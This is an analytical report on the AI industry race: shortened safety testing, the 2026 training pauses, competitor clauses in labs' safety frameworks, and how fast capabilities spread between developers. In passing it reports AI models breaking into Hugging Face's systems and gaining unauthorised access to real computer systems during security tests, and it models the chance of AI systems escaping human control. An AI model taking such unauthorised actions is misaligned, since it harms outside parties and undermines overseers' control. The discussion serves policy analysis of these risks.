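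Automation could also explain shorter testing inside the companies, since automated tests can do in days what once took months of manual work. But outside testers have been struggling with rising costs. In July 2026, some of them told Axios they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* describes testers sharing one connection to the model and hitting its usage limits before they could finish large tests. Tests also need more compute as models improve. One evaluation company said a harder hacking benchmark would require it to buy unpublished software flaws, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each.

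Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testing periods are short because companies give access voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with them. This explains why testers can't insist on more time but not why companies offer so little, and competition is a plausible reason for that. The testers gave Axios no figures on how much time they have lost across the industry.

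Companies have also released models before publishing their safety reports, usually called system cards. Swan reports that Google published Gemini 2.5 Pro's system card weeks after the model came out, and that xAI had still not published one for Grok 3. OpenAI decided that GPT-4.1 didn't need one because the model wasn't "cutting edge". When a report is late, the public is already using the model before outsiders can check the tests, though the delay doesn't prove that the tests were rushed.

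More recent practice is mixed. Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026 with a system card of at least 319 pages (Zvi, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*), and Anthropic worked with the US government and the UK AI Security Institute in the weeks before the launch. But in September, Anthropic didn't let the institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, found no explanation for the change and notes that the institute had reported unauthorised actions by the previous Mythos only weeks earlier. Anthropic was offering the new model only to selected American organisations, so a rush to the mass market is an unlikely reason.

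### Emergencies declared over a rival's model

Google declared a "code red" in 2022 over OpenAI's ChatGPT, which Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, thought might threaten the company's search business. Three years later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a code red over Google's Gemini 3 (Goldman, 2025).

Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025. It scored 153 on Epoch AI's index, three points above OpenAI's best model. On 1 December, Altman sent staff a memo calling for a "surge" of work on ChatGPT. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025), he also told them to delay other projects, including AI agents and advertising. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, four weeks after GPT-5.1, and the Pro version scored 155, which put OpenAI back in first place.

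It looks as though a rival prompted OpenAI to release GPT-5.2 early, but OpenAI denied this. Fidji Simo, who ran its applications business, told reporters that the company had been building the model for many months. Simo said the code red had helped, but "that's not the reason it is coming out this week in particular". Outside customers had been trying the model for several weeks. Kahn (2025) points out in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* that OpenAI must therefore have finished it before Altman sent the memo.

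By Simo's account, OpenAI did not build GPT-5.2 in ten days to answer Google. OpenAI might still have waited longer to launch the finished model if Gemini 3 had been weaker. The episode shows that a rival's release can make a company move people and compute between projects within two weeks. Moving staff to ChatGPT doesn't mean OpenAI cut safety tests, though, and Simo said the company releases a model only when it is confident that staff have followed its safety procedures.

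Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT* reports that Google's model did less damage than Altman had feared, and that OpenAI expected to end the code red in January. Developers can evidently overestimate a rival even after its model is released.

### Resignations and warnings from employees

*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists several senior researchers who have left AI companies over safety since 2023. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the risks. Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 amid disputes over how much to prioritize safety. Jan Leike left the same month and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that the world was in peril.

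Leike's complaint supports the claim that OpenAI was neglecting safety, but he blamed the company's desire for new products, which it might have had even without competitors. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, blamed the race directly, saying that OpenAI and Anthropic were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Joe Benton, a safety researcher still at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, also supported it but added that Anthropic was trying its best.

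Some employees who stayed agree with those who resigned in protest, which matters because people who resign in protest are not a representative sample of staff. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote that no lab had made enough progress on alignment and monitoring to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. In July, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had asked the US government to help build a way to slow frontier development if necessary. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the letter, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it.

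Executives rarely ask for limits on their own business, so the letter is good evidence that they feel unable to slow down alone. But public calls for rules are easy to make, as the New York legislator Alex Bores pointed out. He accused technology companies of calling for rules while paying lobbyists to fight them, and cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for compulsory outside audits. The public statements also describe the race only in general terms, and don't identify a particular test that a company dropped because a competitor was about to launch.

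### The training pauses of 2026

The best evidence that the race can be stopped is that the two leading companies both stopped some of their training in the summer of 2026. In July, during an internal safety test, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In response, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes great cost and delays to the company's research. OpenAI held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on 28 August. Its new monitoring system uses roughly a fifth as much compute as the activity it monitors.

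OpenAI also slowed one model, Astra, which it later released as GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August it announced that it couldn't rule out "critical" hacking abilities in the model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that OpenAI's safety framework required it to slow development until it had suitable safeguards, but that a competitor clause lets it relax requirements if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model. By 1 September, when it published *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI had decided that Astra did reach the critical level and that its safeguards were good enough for release.

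After Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, Anthropic stopped outside hacking tests of unreleased models and suspended the riskier parts of their reinforcement learning for several weeks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also describes a slowdown that began before any of these incidents. In April the company stopped all changes to its reinforcement-learning environments (the tasks in which models practise) for about a month, and found problems in more than 10% of them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams paused most new features.

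These decisions were expensive. Willison (2026) quotes Dean Ball, who was OpenAI's head of strategic futures by September, as arguing that developers earn back much of a model's training cost in its first few months on sale, before rivals catch up. Each week of delay shortens that period. Companies that accept this cost can evidently put safety ahead of speed at least some of the time, which contradicts the strongest version of the race argument.

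The pauses don't refute the weaker version of the claim, because they were short and partial. Astra reached the public on 3 September, 27 days after OpenAI announced that it was slowing down. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April, Opus 4.8 on 28 May and Fable 5 on 9 June, all during or soon after its April freeze. The summer pauses also came after accidents that had embarrassed both companies and harmed outsiders. And OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down at about the same time, so neither gave the other much of an advantage.

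Anthropic's account also contains some evidence of haste. By spring 2026 the company was producing training environments faster than its systems could check them, and human reviewers sometimes dismissed warnings that turned out to be correct. Anthropic doesn't say that competition caused this, but the race argument predicts this kind of lapse. In *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026), former OpenAI employee Steven Adler called the pauses a good first step but said the industry needed predictable slowdowns that outsiders could verify.

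The companies may have had other reasons for slowing down. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, mentions suspicions that they wanted to control their spending before going public, or had run out of compute. A shortage of compute fits poorly with OpenAI's decision to use so much of it for monitoring. Nolan suggests that the two companies had begun competing to look the most careful, without slowing down so much that they lost customers. That would be a modest race to the top, and it began after accidents had made the risks visible to everyone.

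### Google's late flagship

Google's delay in releasing Gemini 3.5 Pro in 2026 had more to do with the model's performance than with caution. At Google's May conference, Pichai announced that the model would come out in June. In July, Bloomberg reported that it was months behind schedule, and it had not been released by 3 September. Android Authority, drawing on Bloomberg's report, identifies disappointing coding performance as one of the main problems. Google had updated the training data to improve the model's coding, without much success.

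While its flagship model was missing, Google released its smaller, cheaper Flash models at a record pace, according to Shao (2026) in *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*. Counting every release would therefore make Google look fast just as its employees worried that OpenAI and Anthropic were pulling ahead.

Shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell nearly 3% on news of the delay, Outlook Business reports. But the company had a commercial reason to wait, because releasing a flagship that was worse at coding than Claude or GPT would have shown how far behind Google was. Competition can therefore delay a release as well as speed it up, though in this case Google used the extra time to make the model more capable.

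## The argument that one developer's restraint changes little

OpenAI and Anthropic both gave up weeks of training in the summer of 2026. A common view is that sacrifices like these do the world very little good. If a rival will have the same capability in a few weeks anyway, a developer that holds back loses revenue and perhaps its place at the front, and delays the danger only slightly. This is a counterfactual argument because it compares the result of restraint with what would have happened without it.

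In a stronger version of the argument, restraint does harm. If the most careful developer holds back, a less careful company takes the lead and gains the customers, money and influence over regulation that come with it.

"Holding back" can mean delaying a release, stopping development, or keeping a safeguard that rivals do without. How much a company gives up depends heavily on which of these it does. A company that only delays a release, for example, can keep working on its next model.

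### Competitor clauses in safety frameworks

Some developers have brought this argument into their safety frameworks, the policies that set out the safeguards they require for dangerous models, through competitor clauses like OpenAI's. Thirteen organisations had published frameworks as of October 2025. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that at least six of the thirteen took rivals' models into account, explicitly or implicitly: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

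Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, allowed the company to loosen its own restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. A year later, Anthropic widened the exception to cover any rival that had crossed, or was about to cross, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, if the rival's actions posed a serious risk to the world.

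In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that lets it lower its safeguards in response to a rival. The clause applies if the rival lacks comparable protections for a model that significantly increases existing risks of severe harm ("High") or creates a new kind of threat ("Critical"). OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" this and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Its safeguards must also remain "more protective than the other AI developer".

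In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that adopting its own protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September but kept a narrower exception, which allows the company to reduce security against theft for a model that is no more capable than publicly available models with weaker protection.

Under Meta's February 2025 framework, a model is critical only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". Once a rival's model makes the same catastrophe possible, Meta could conclude that its own model isn't critical, without needing an exception to the framework. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies this test in practice.

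The table compares these provisions with Anthropic's current rules, which it rewrote in 2026.

| Framework | Trigger | Who decides | Required disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival has a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee | The change itself, and information showing that OpenAI's safeguards are still stronger than the rival's |
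| Anthropic, July 2026 | Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high, but goes ahead partly because rivals pose similar risks | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, plus the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust if the comparison plays a major role | How its models and safeguards compare with rivals', how this affected the decision, the benefits of going ahead, and its efforts to warn the public and encourage regulation |
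| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Public models with weaker security are about as capable | Not specified in the clause | Not specified in the clause |
| Meta, February 2025 | The catastrophe could happen without Meta's model | Not specified in the definition | Not specified in the definition |

OpenAI may change its rules again. In August 2026 it announced that it was rewriting the framework because its models were reaching or approaching the critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

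### Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Many people took this as a promise to pause if necessary, although the competitor clause made it conditional. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic issued version 3.0, which dropped that language. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted by PC Gamer. Semafor reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently made similar remarks, suggesting that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

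The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, Anthropic still promises to maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. The old policy would also have eventually required security strong enough to stop a government from stealing its models. The new policy only recommends that level of security for the industry.

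Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the revision also reversed the default for future models. Anthropic used to start from a high standard, which it could lower if rivals were careless. It now starts from a lower standard, which it raises if rivals raise theirs or if it has a clear lead. The revision did not weaken any safeguard already in place.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, commits the company to delay in two cases. Both involve "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or that help double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. It will stop waiting if it no longer believes it has a significant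 lead. If competitors have such models, and all of those competitors have strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay until its own measures are at least as good.

Neither commitment covers a careless rival close behind, which is the situation people worry about most. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations too, but it doesn't promise to. Its obligations therefore depend on how far ahead it is. It has to wait for a strong safety argument if rivals are a year behind, but it may not have to if they are a few weeks behind.

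OpenAI and Anthropic also place the burden of proof differently. OpenAI must confirm that a rival is careless before it relaxes its rules. Anthropic has to delay only if it has clear evidence that it is alone at the frontier, or strong evidence that its rivals are careful. Developers usually know little about each other's internal models, so in most cases OpenAI's strict rule stays in force and Anthropic's duty to delay is never triggered. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

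### Whether anyone has used a competitor clause

No developer appears to have invoked one of these clauses. In July 2026, Anthropic wrote that the situation it was preparing for, in which one developer pauses while less careful ones continue, "has not yet arisen". When OpenAI rated Astra as Critical, it justified the release by arguing that its safeguards were sufficient, not by pointing to a rival. Google and Meta haven't announced that they invoked their clauses, but this is weaker evidence because the clauses don't require them to announce anything.

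A company also has no use for such a clause while it considers its own models safe enough, even if it underestimates their risk. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity blogger's reading of the company's report, notes that Anthropic raised its ratings for two of four kinds of risk, but neither went above "low". METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's earlier claim, from February, that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research, and concluded that the company hadn't adequately supported it.

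### Anthropic's case against pausing alone

In June 2026, Anthropic applied the argument to a complete pause. Its *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors. Favaro and Clark think more time to prepare would probably be good for the world, but they warn that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up.

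They write that one laboratory could pause immediately, but that this would accomplish much less than a joint pause. Another company would take the lead, and the wider public deliberation they think is missing still wouldn't happen. They expect Anthropic would slow down or pause if the other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

The argument could be right, but Anthropic has an obvious interest in this conclusion because it would lose a great deal by pausing. Fortune (2026) pointed out that the company had confidentially filed for a stock-market listing only a week earlier, and that investors had recently valued it at $965 billion.

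Favaro and Clark mostly compare a lone pause with a joint one. A company deciding whether to pause alone also has to compare pausing with carrying on, and a lone pause could be much worse than a joint one but still better than carrying on. A lone pause might also make a joint one more likely. Williams and Freund think a pause by Anthropic under its old policy would have been a credible signal that the risks were serious, which could have pushed others to act.

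### How much time restraint buys

Suppose a leading developer finishes a model with a dangerous new capability in week 0. If it releases the model at once, its closest rival learns from it and catches up in week 8. If the leader keeps the model secret, the rival has to work everything out for itself and releases its own version in week 12.

Releasing a model can help rivals catch up, so lags measured after past releases understate what restraint could achieve, unless rivals would have needed just as long without that help. An executive who sees that rivals caught up in 8 weeks after past releases may conclude that withholding the model would gain the world 8 weeks, when it would actually gain 12.

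A temporary delay also shortens the leader's lead by less than the length of the delay. In this example, learning from the leader makes the rival 1.5 times as fast. If the leader waits 6 weeks before releasing, the rival does half the work alone in that time and the other half, learning from the release, in 4 more weeks. It finishes after 10 weeks, 2 weeks later than if the leader had released immediately, so the leader loses only 4 weeks of its 8-week lead.

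These gains depend on secrecy. If the leader announces what its unreleased model can do, or a researcher takes the method to another company, the rival still gets some of the help and arrives between week 8 and week 12. If there are several rivals, the time gained through restraint depends on the fastest one.

Whether 12 weeks is "almost nothing" depends on what people can do with it. Favaro and Clark report that in the first weeks of Project Glasswing, an Anthropic effort to find flaws in important software, Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious ones. Twelve weeks of warning is useful to people fixing software, but it would be far less useful against a biological threat if the defence were a vaccine that took years to develop.

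### When every developer makes the same argument

Suppose there are four leading developers. A finishes its model in week 0. Without help, B, C and D would finish theirs in weeks 12, 14 and 16, and a fifth developer would finish in week 52. Each releases its model as soon as it is ready, unless it has decided to hold back.

| Who holds back | First release anywhere | Time gained by the latest developer to join |
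|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Week 0 | – |
| A | Week 12 | 12 weeks |
| A and B | Week 14 | 2 weeks |
| A, B and C | Week 16 | 2 weeks |
| A, B, C and D | Week 52 | 36 weeks |

If the others carry on, A can truthfully say that holding back would gain only 12 weeks. B, C and D can each say that holding back would gain nothing, because A will already have released its model. These estimates add up to 12 weeks, but if all four developers hold back, they gain a year.

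Each developer's arithmetic is correct, but its conclusion depends mostly on the assumption that the others won't hold back. If A, B and C were already holding back, D's restraint would be worth 36 weeks, more than that of the other three combined. A developer that says its restraint would change little is therefore predicting that its rivals won't hold back. By acting on that prediction, it helps make the same prediction correct when its rivals make it.

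Courts have faced a similar problem. Williams and colleagues describe a worker exposed to asbestos in five mines, where exposure in any two would have been enough to cause cancer. Each mining company can say that the worker would have become ill even if it had taken precautions. In some jurisdictions, courts would hold all five liable anyway.

The example also assumes that the harm begins when anyone releases the capability, and that later releases add no further harm. This is most plausible for deliberate misuse, but even there it holds only if a criminal knows about the most dangerous model, can easily switch to it, and gains nothing from combining it with another. Williams and colleagues doubt that all three conditions usually hold. A criminal might use the best-known model, so weaker safeguards on that model would make an attack more likely even if a more dangerous one were available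 elsewhere.

The argument applies poorly to accidents. If one company's chatbot sometimes gives harmful medical advice, a second careless company exposes more people to such advice. The same applies to losing control of an AI system. If each developer's model has an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, four such models have a 3.9% chance that at least one will. A developer that prevents its own model from escaping reduces the total risk, whatever its rivals do.

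### Arguments for and against the clauses

The best defence of competitor clauses is that a voluntary rule binds only the companies willing to follow it. Anthropic argues that if the careful companies have to stop while the others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful companies would also lose the advanced models they need for safety research and some of their influence over the rest of the industry.

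Strict promises can also encourage dishonesty, because a company that must pause when a model crosses a threshold has a reason not to admit it. Williams and Freund therefore prefer an openly conditional policy to a strict one that the company wouldn't follow. They were at first rather negative about Anthropic's revision but came to see it more favourably, partly because Anthropic now has to publish regular reports on its overall level of risk.

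This defence works better for long pauses than for short delays. In the example above, the leader could withhold its model for almost 12 weeks and still release it first. Even a company a few months behind would have a fairly advanced model for its safety research. But if a company halted development until researchers had solved a hard safety problem, it could fall so far behind that its research and opinions no longer mattered much.

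Critics reply that the clauses can make every company's commitments as weak as those of its least careful rival. Once one company drops a safeguard, others can use that as an excuse to drop theirs. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the rival gives limited reassurance if the rival has hardly any safeguards. Its other condition, that overall risk must not meaningfully increase, is stricter, but OpenAI decides what counts as meaningful.

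Small increases in risk can also add up. Suppose five developers each relax their safeguards twice, and each change raises the total risk by 2%. Each one might seem too small to matter, but after all ten the risk is 22% higher. Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" problem and think it could happen even if every developer measured its own contribution correctly.

A company is unlikely to measure correctly whether a rival's model justifies relaxing its own safeguards. To use a clause that allows this properly, it has to work out how capable the rival's model is, how good the rival's safeguards are, and what would happen if it relaxed its own. In May 2025, Anthropic couldn't say for certain whether its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed a danger threshold. Judging another company's model is harder, since many of its safeguards may be secret. A company that wants to release quickly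 is also likely to overestimate its rival's capabilities and underestimate the rival's safeguards, because both errors suit it.

These criticisms apply most strongly to Google's and Meta's provisions, because neither requires the company to publish the comparison, so outsiders couldn't correct a mistake. OpenAI's clause at least gives outsiders something to check. Anthropic's policy also provides for strengthening safeguards in response to competitors. If one introduces a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, Anthropic promises a serious effort to match it, though it won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

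## What "spreading within weeks" can mean

Holding back a model gives the world more time if rivals need a year to match it than if they need three weeks. Many people now put that lag in weeks, but they don't all define it the same way. The lag for a single model can be a few days or more than half a year, depending on the definition.

### Where the claim comes from

Earlier versions of the claim described rivals catching up more slowly. In October 2024, *OpenAI's lead over other AI companies has largely vanished* (Kahn, 2024) reported that competitors had, over the previous year, worn down OpenAI's once commanding lead. By late February 2026, Fast Company Middle East's *New AI models are losing their edge almost immediately* said that competitors "can now match state-of-the-art systems in weeks". Its main example is Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released on 5 February. Within a week,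 Z.ai released GLM-5, which many people on social media called a cut-price Opus.

The same article quotes Shayne Longpre, an AI policy researcher at MIT, who puts the gap between the best closed models and open-weight ones at three to six months. Estimates varied in June too. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) describes excitement over Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which seemed to match Claude Opus 4.8 on long autonomous tasks. Anthropic had released Opus 4.8 less than four weeks earlier. Yet David Sacks, until recently the White House's AI czar, had just put the American lead over China at six to nine months.

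These figures conflict less than they seem to. The short ones measure the number of days between two launches, on the assumption that the later model is as good as the earlier one. Longpre's figure is based on Epoch AI's tracking of what the models can do.

People often explain fast catching up by comparing it to the four-minute mile. Roger Bannister first ran one in May 1954, and John Landy ran a faster one 46 days later. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) uses the phrase for cases in which one company's breakthrough shows others that it can be done, so they put a lot of effort into doing it too. But Landy had already run 4:02 several times before Bannister's record, so he might have broken four minutes that summer anyway. AI companies could likewise reach the same point at about the same time without inspiring one another, because they read the same published research, hire from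 the same pool of people and buy similar chips.

### GLM-5 and Claude Opus 4.6

Z.ai can't have built GLM-5 in response to Opus 4.6. On 6 February, one day after Anthropic launched Opus 4.6, an anonymous model called Pony Alpha appeared on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. Z.ai later confirmed it was GLM-5. Hugging Face's *GLM-5* (2026) notes that Z.ai had already announced a release around the Lunar New Year, and the official launch followed on 11 February.

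Training alone would have taken far longer than a week. Z.ai's technical report, *GLM-5* (2026), describes training on 28.5 trillion tokens (fragments of text), followed by three rounds of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI assumes that a company needs about three months for a training run even if it knows a rival's methods from the day of release. The interval between the two launches is therefore a result of the companies' schedules and can't be used to measure how fast Z.ai can copy Anthropic.

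GLM-5 also didn't match Opus 4.6. Z.ai compared it mainly with the previous version, Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released on 24 November 2025. Some coverage confused the two versions. VentureBeat's *Z.ai's open source GLM-5 achieves record low hallucination rate* (2026) compared GLM-5's 77.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, with 80.9% for Opus 4.6. Hugging Face lists 80.9% as the score of Opus 4.5 and points out that Z.ai had left Opus 4.6 out of its comparison. The two versions score about the same on this test anyway, with 79% for Opus 4.6 and 77% for Opus 4.5 on Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.6* page.

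The models are easier to compare on SWE-rebench, a harder test. It keeps adding newly reported software bugs, so models are less likely to have seen the solutions in training. Opus 4.6 solved 52.9% of the January 2026 tasks, Opus 4.5 solved 43.8% and GLM-5 solved 42.1%. The difference between GLM-5 and Opus 4.5 is within the margin of error, but GLM-5 trails Opus 4.6 by almost seven times the standard error of that difference.

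GLM-5 did better on a test of office work run by Artificial Analysis, whose *GLM-5* (2026) ranks only Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 above it. But according to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6* announcement, Opus 4.6 scored about 144 points higher than GPT-5.2, which on the test's chess-style rating scale means winning about 70% of direct comparisons. GLM-5 trailed Opus 4.6 by even more.

A fairer reading is that Z.ai roughly matched Opus 4.5 on some tests within 11 weeks. Even that may not be how long replication took. Eleven weeks is slightly less than Epoch AI's three months, so Z.ai had probably begun training GLM-5 before Opus 4.5 came out. Its previous model, GLM-4.7, had also scored 41.3% on the same SWE-rebench tasks, so Z.ai may have matched Opus 4.5 on this measure before it finished GLM-5.

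### One capability, several lags

A capability can spread in at least six senses. The table applies them to GLM-5 as a rival to Opus 4.5 and measures each lag from Opus 4.5's release.

| Sense of "spread" | What happened | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| A rival matches a benchmark score | GLM-5 tied with Opus 4.5 on SWE-rebench | 11 weeks or less |
| A rival's product is equally useful | GLM-5 still trailed at finishing whole tasks and handled only text | More than 11 weeks |
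| A rival learns the technique | Anthropic keeps its methods secret | Unknown |
| Anyone can download the capability | Z.ai published GLM-5's weights | 11 weeks |
| The capability runs on cheap hardware | Developers released a compressed version that works offline | About 13 weeks, if compression did little damage |
| Many people use it | OpenRouter users sent Pony Alpha over 40 billion tokens on its first day, when it was free | Depends on how many users count as "many" |

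A matching score is the easiest of these to achieve, and companies can choose which scores to publish. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, it published results on 35 benchmarks, and Kimi beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) notes that these included no tests of hacking, very long documents or advanced mathematics. In independent tests, Kimi K3 beat every American model at building attractive web pages, but in research-level mathematics it still trailed the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro. Someone could use Kimi K3's results to claim that China had caught up completely or that it was more than seven months behind.

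Rivals often take longer to match a model's usefulness than its benchmark scores. Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on the tests Cloutier and colleagues compiled, but they preferred Fable for their daily work. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's better products and partly to developers tuning their models to public benchmarks. Z.ai's own tests of GLM-5 show the same difference on a smaller scale. GLM-5 satisfied most of the individual requirements in web-design projects about as well as Opus 4.5, but was less likely to get a whole project right. When Z.ai chained coding tasks together, so that a mistake in one could break the next, Opus 4.5 was well ahead.

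The weights of GLM-5 take up about 1,490 gigabytes in their original form. Hugging Face estimated that running even a reduced-precision version would require at least eight of Nvidia's H200 data-centre chips, and expected 99% of users to rely on an online service. Someone with only a laptop therefore can't run the downloaded model, but a company or government with a modest number of chips can, without asking Z.ai.

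The price of a capability also takes time to fall. IMD's *AI keeps getting cheaper* reports that OpenAI charged $60 per million tokens for GPT-3 in late 2021, and that equally good models cost six cents three years later. The newest models stayed expensive throughout. More recently, cheaper equivalents have appeared sooner. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that GLM-5.2 ranked alongside OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in June at about a fifth of the cost.

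A capability can become common while the leader stays just as far ahead. Pilz, Heim and Brown explain this with two effects of cheaper, more efficient training. The "access effect" is that more developers can afford to reach a given level of performance. The "performance effect" is that each developer can get more performance from the same budget, which the biggest spenders can use to reach new capabilities first. A cheap model that matches last year's leader is therefore evidence that last year's capability has spread, but not that the leader's advantage has shrunk.

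### Replication and independent discovery

Strictly speaking, diffusion means that a developer obtains something another developer already had, such as a model's weights, code, training data or underlying idea. The developer might download it, steal it or replicate it. In replication, the developer redoes the work after learning of the original, and may know only that the result is possible. In independent discovery, the developer learns nothing from the one that succeeded first, though both probably relied on the same earlier research.

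The dates alone don't show whether a rival replicated a capability or discovered it independently. A rival that arrives six weeks after the leader might have copied the leader or might have been six weeks behind all along. This matters because secrecy can slow replication but not independent discovery.

Developers usually do some of both. GLM-5 uses a method DeepSeek had published that focuses a model's computation on the most relevant parts of a long text. Z.ai reports that the method cuts the computation for that step by a factor of 1.5 to 2. The technique clearly spread from DeepSeek to Z.ai, but it reduced the computation needed to run GLM-5 and did not make the model match Opus 4.6. Z.ai also used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to grade some of its tests, so it was well aware of Anthropic's work, although Fast Company Middle East found no suggestion that it had borrowed from Opus.

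Real replication within weeks is most plausible when a rival doesn't have to start from scratch. Longpre argues that much recent progress comes from work done after pretraining, such as further reinforcement learning, giving the model more time to reason, or enabling it to handle longer documents. A rival that already has a strong pretrained model could add some of these improvements without repeating the longest stage of training, but it would still have to work out what the leader had done. Epoch AI estimates that Z.ai and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. They would have less reason to use scarce chips this way if they could simply copy the leader's methods.

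### When the clock starts

The date a leader reaches a capability can mean at least three things: when its internal model is ready, when it announces the model, or when customers can use it. These dates can be months apart. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 and released it 218 days later, according to Cloutier and colleagues.

Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, though scaling01 warns that this may not have been the final version. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April and offered it to selected partners. Fable 5, which scaling01 estimates to be about equally capable, became available to the public on 9 June. If a rival had released a model of the same standard on 1 September, its lag would have been 27 weeks from the first staff access, 21 weeks from the announcement and 12 weeks from the public release.

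The right starting date for measuring the lag depends on the question. Someone who wants to know whether releasing a model helps rivals should count from the release, or from the announcement if that was enough for rivals to start work. How long Anthropic was the only one with an ability depends on when both companies' internal models were ready, which outsiders rarely know. For people fixing software before criminals can attack it, the useful period begins when they get access to the model and ends when criminals get access to one as good.

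### Three ways to calculate a gap

Developers release models at intervals, so a follower's score rarely equals any score the leader has recorded. Suppose the leader releases one model on 1 January that scores 140 and another on 1 May that scores 148. The follower then releases a model on 1 July that scores 145. There are three common ways to measure how far behind the follower is.

| Method | Date counted from | Gap |
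|---|---|---|
| The last leading model that the follower beat | 1 January | 6 months |
| The next leading model, which it has not matched | 1 May | 2 months |
| Interpolation between the two | 17 March | About 3.5 months |

Interpolation assumes that the leader improved steadily between its releases. A score of 145 is five-eighths of the way from 140 to 148, so the leader would have reached it 75 days into the 120 between 1 January and 1 May. That date, 17 March, is 106 days before the follower's release. If the leader released each model as soon as it was ready, the true lag must be between two and six months.

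The two-month figure sounds most like "catching up within weeks" and is also the easiest to misread. It measures the time since the leader had the follower's present ability. How long the follower will take to match the leader's present ability can only be forecast at the time of measurement. On 1 July the follower still hasn't matched the model that the leader released on 1 May, and it might not do so until the autumn.

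To avoid depending on two neighbouring releases, scaling01 prefers to fit a trend line to each side's models and measure the distance between the lines. This uses more of the data but is slow to reflect a sudden jump by either side. The choice of index can matter even more than the choice of method. Using interpolation, scaling01 found Kimi K3 about a month and a half behind on Artificial Analysis's index but more than five months behind on a preliminary ECI score.

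### A version that evidence could refute

"Capabilities spread within weeks" is too vague to be wrong. Its supporters can always find some benchmark that some rival matched quickly, and its critics can always find one that nobody has matched. A version that could fail would be:

*For most major new capabilities, at least one rival that had not shown the capability before releases a model that matches it within eight weeks of the first public release.*

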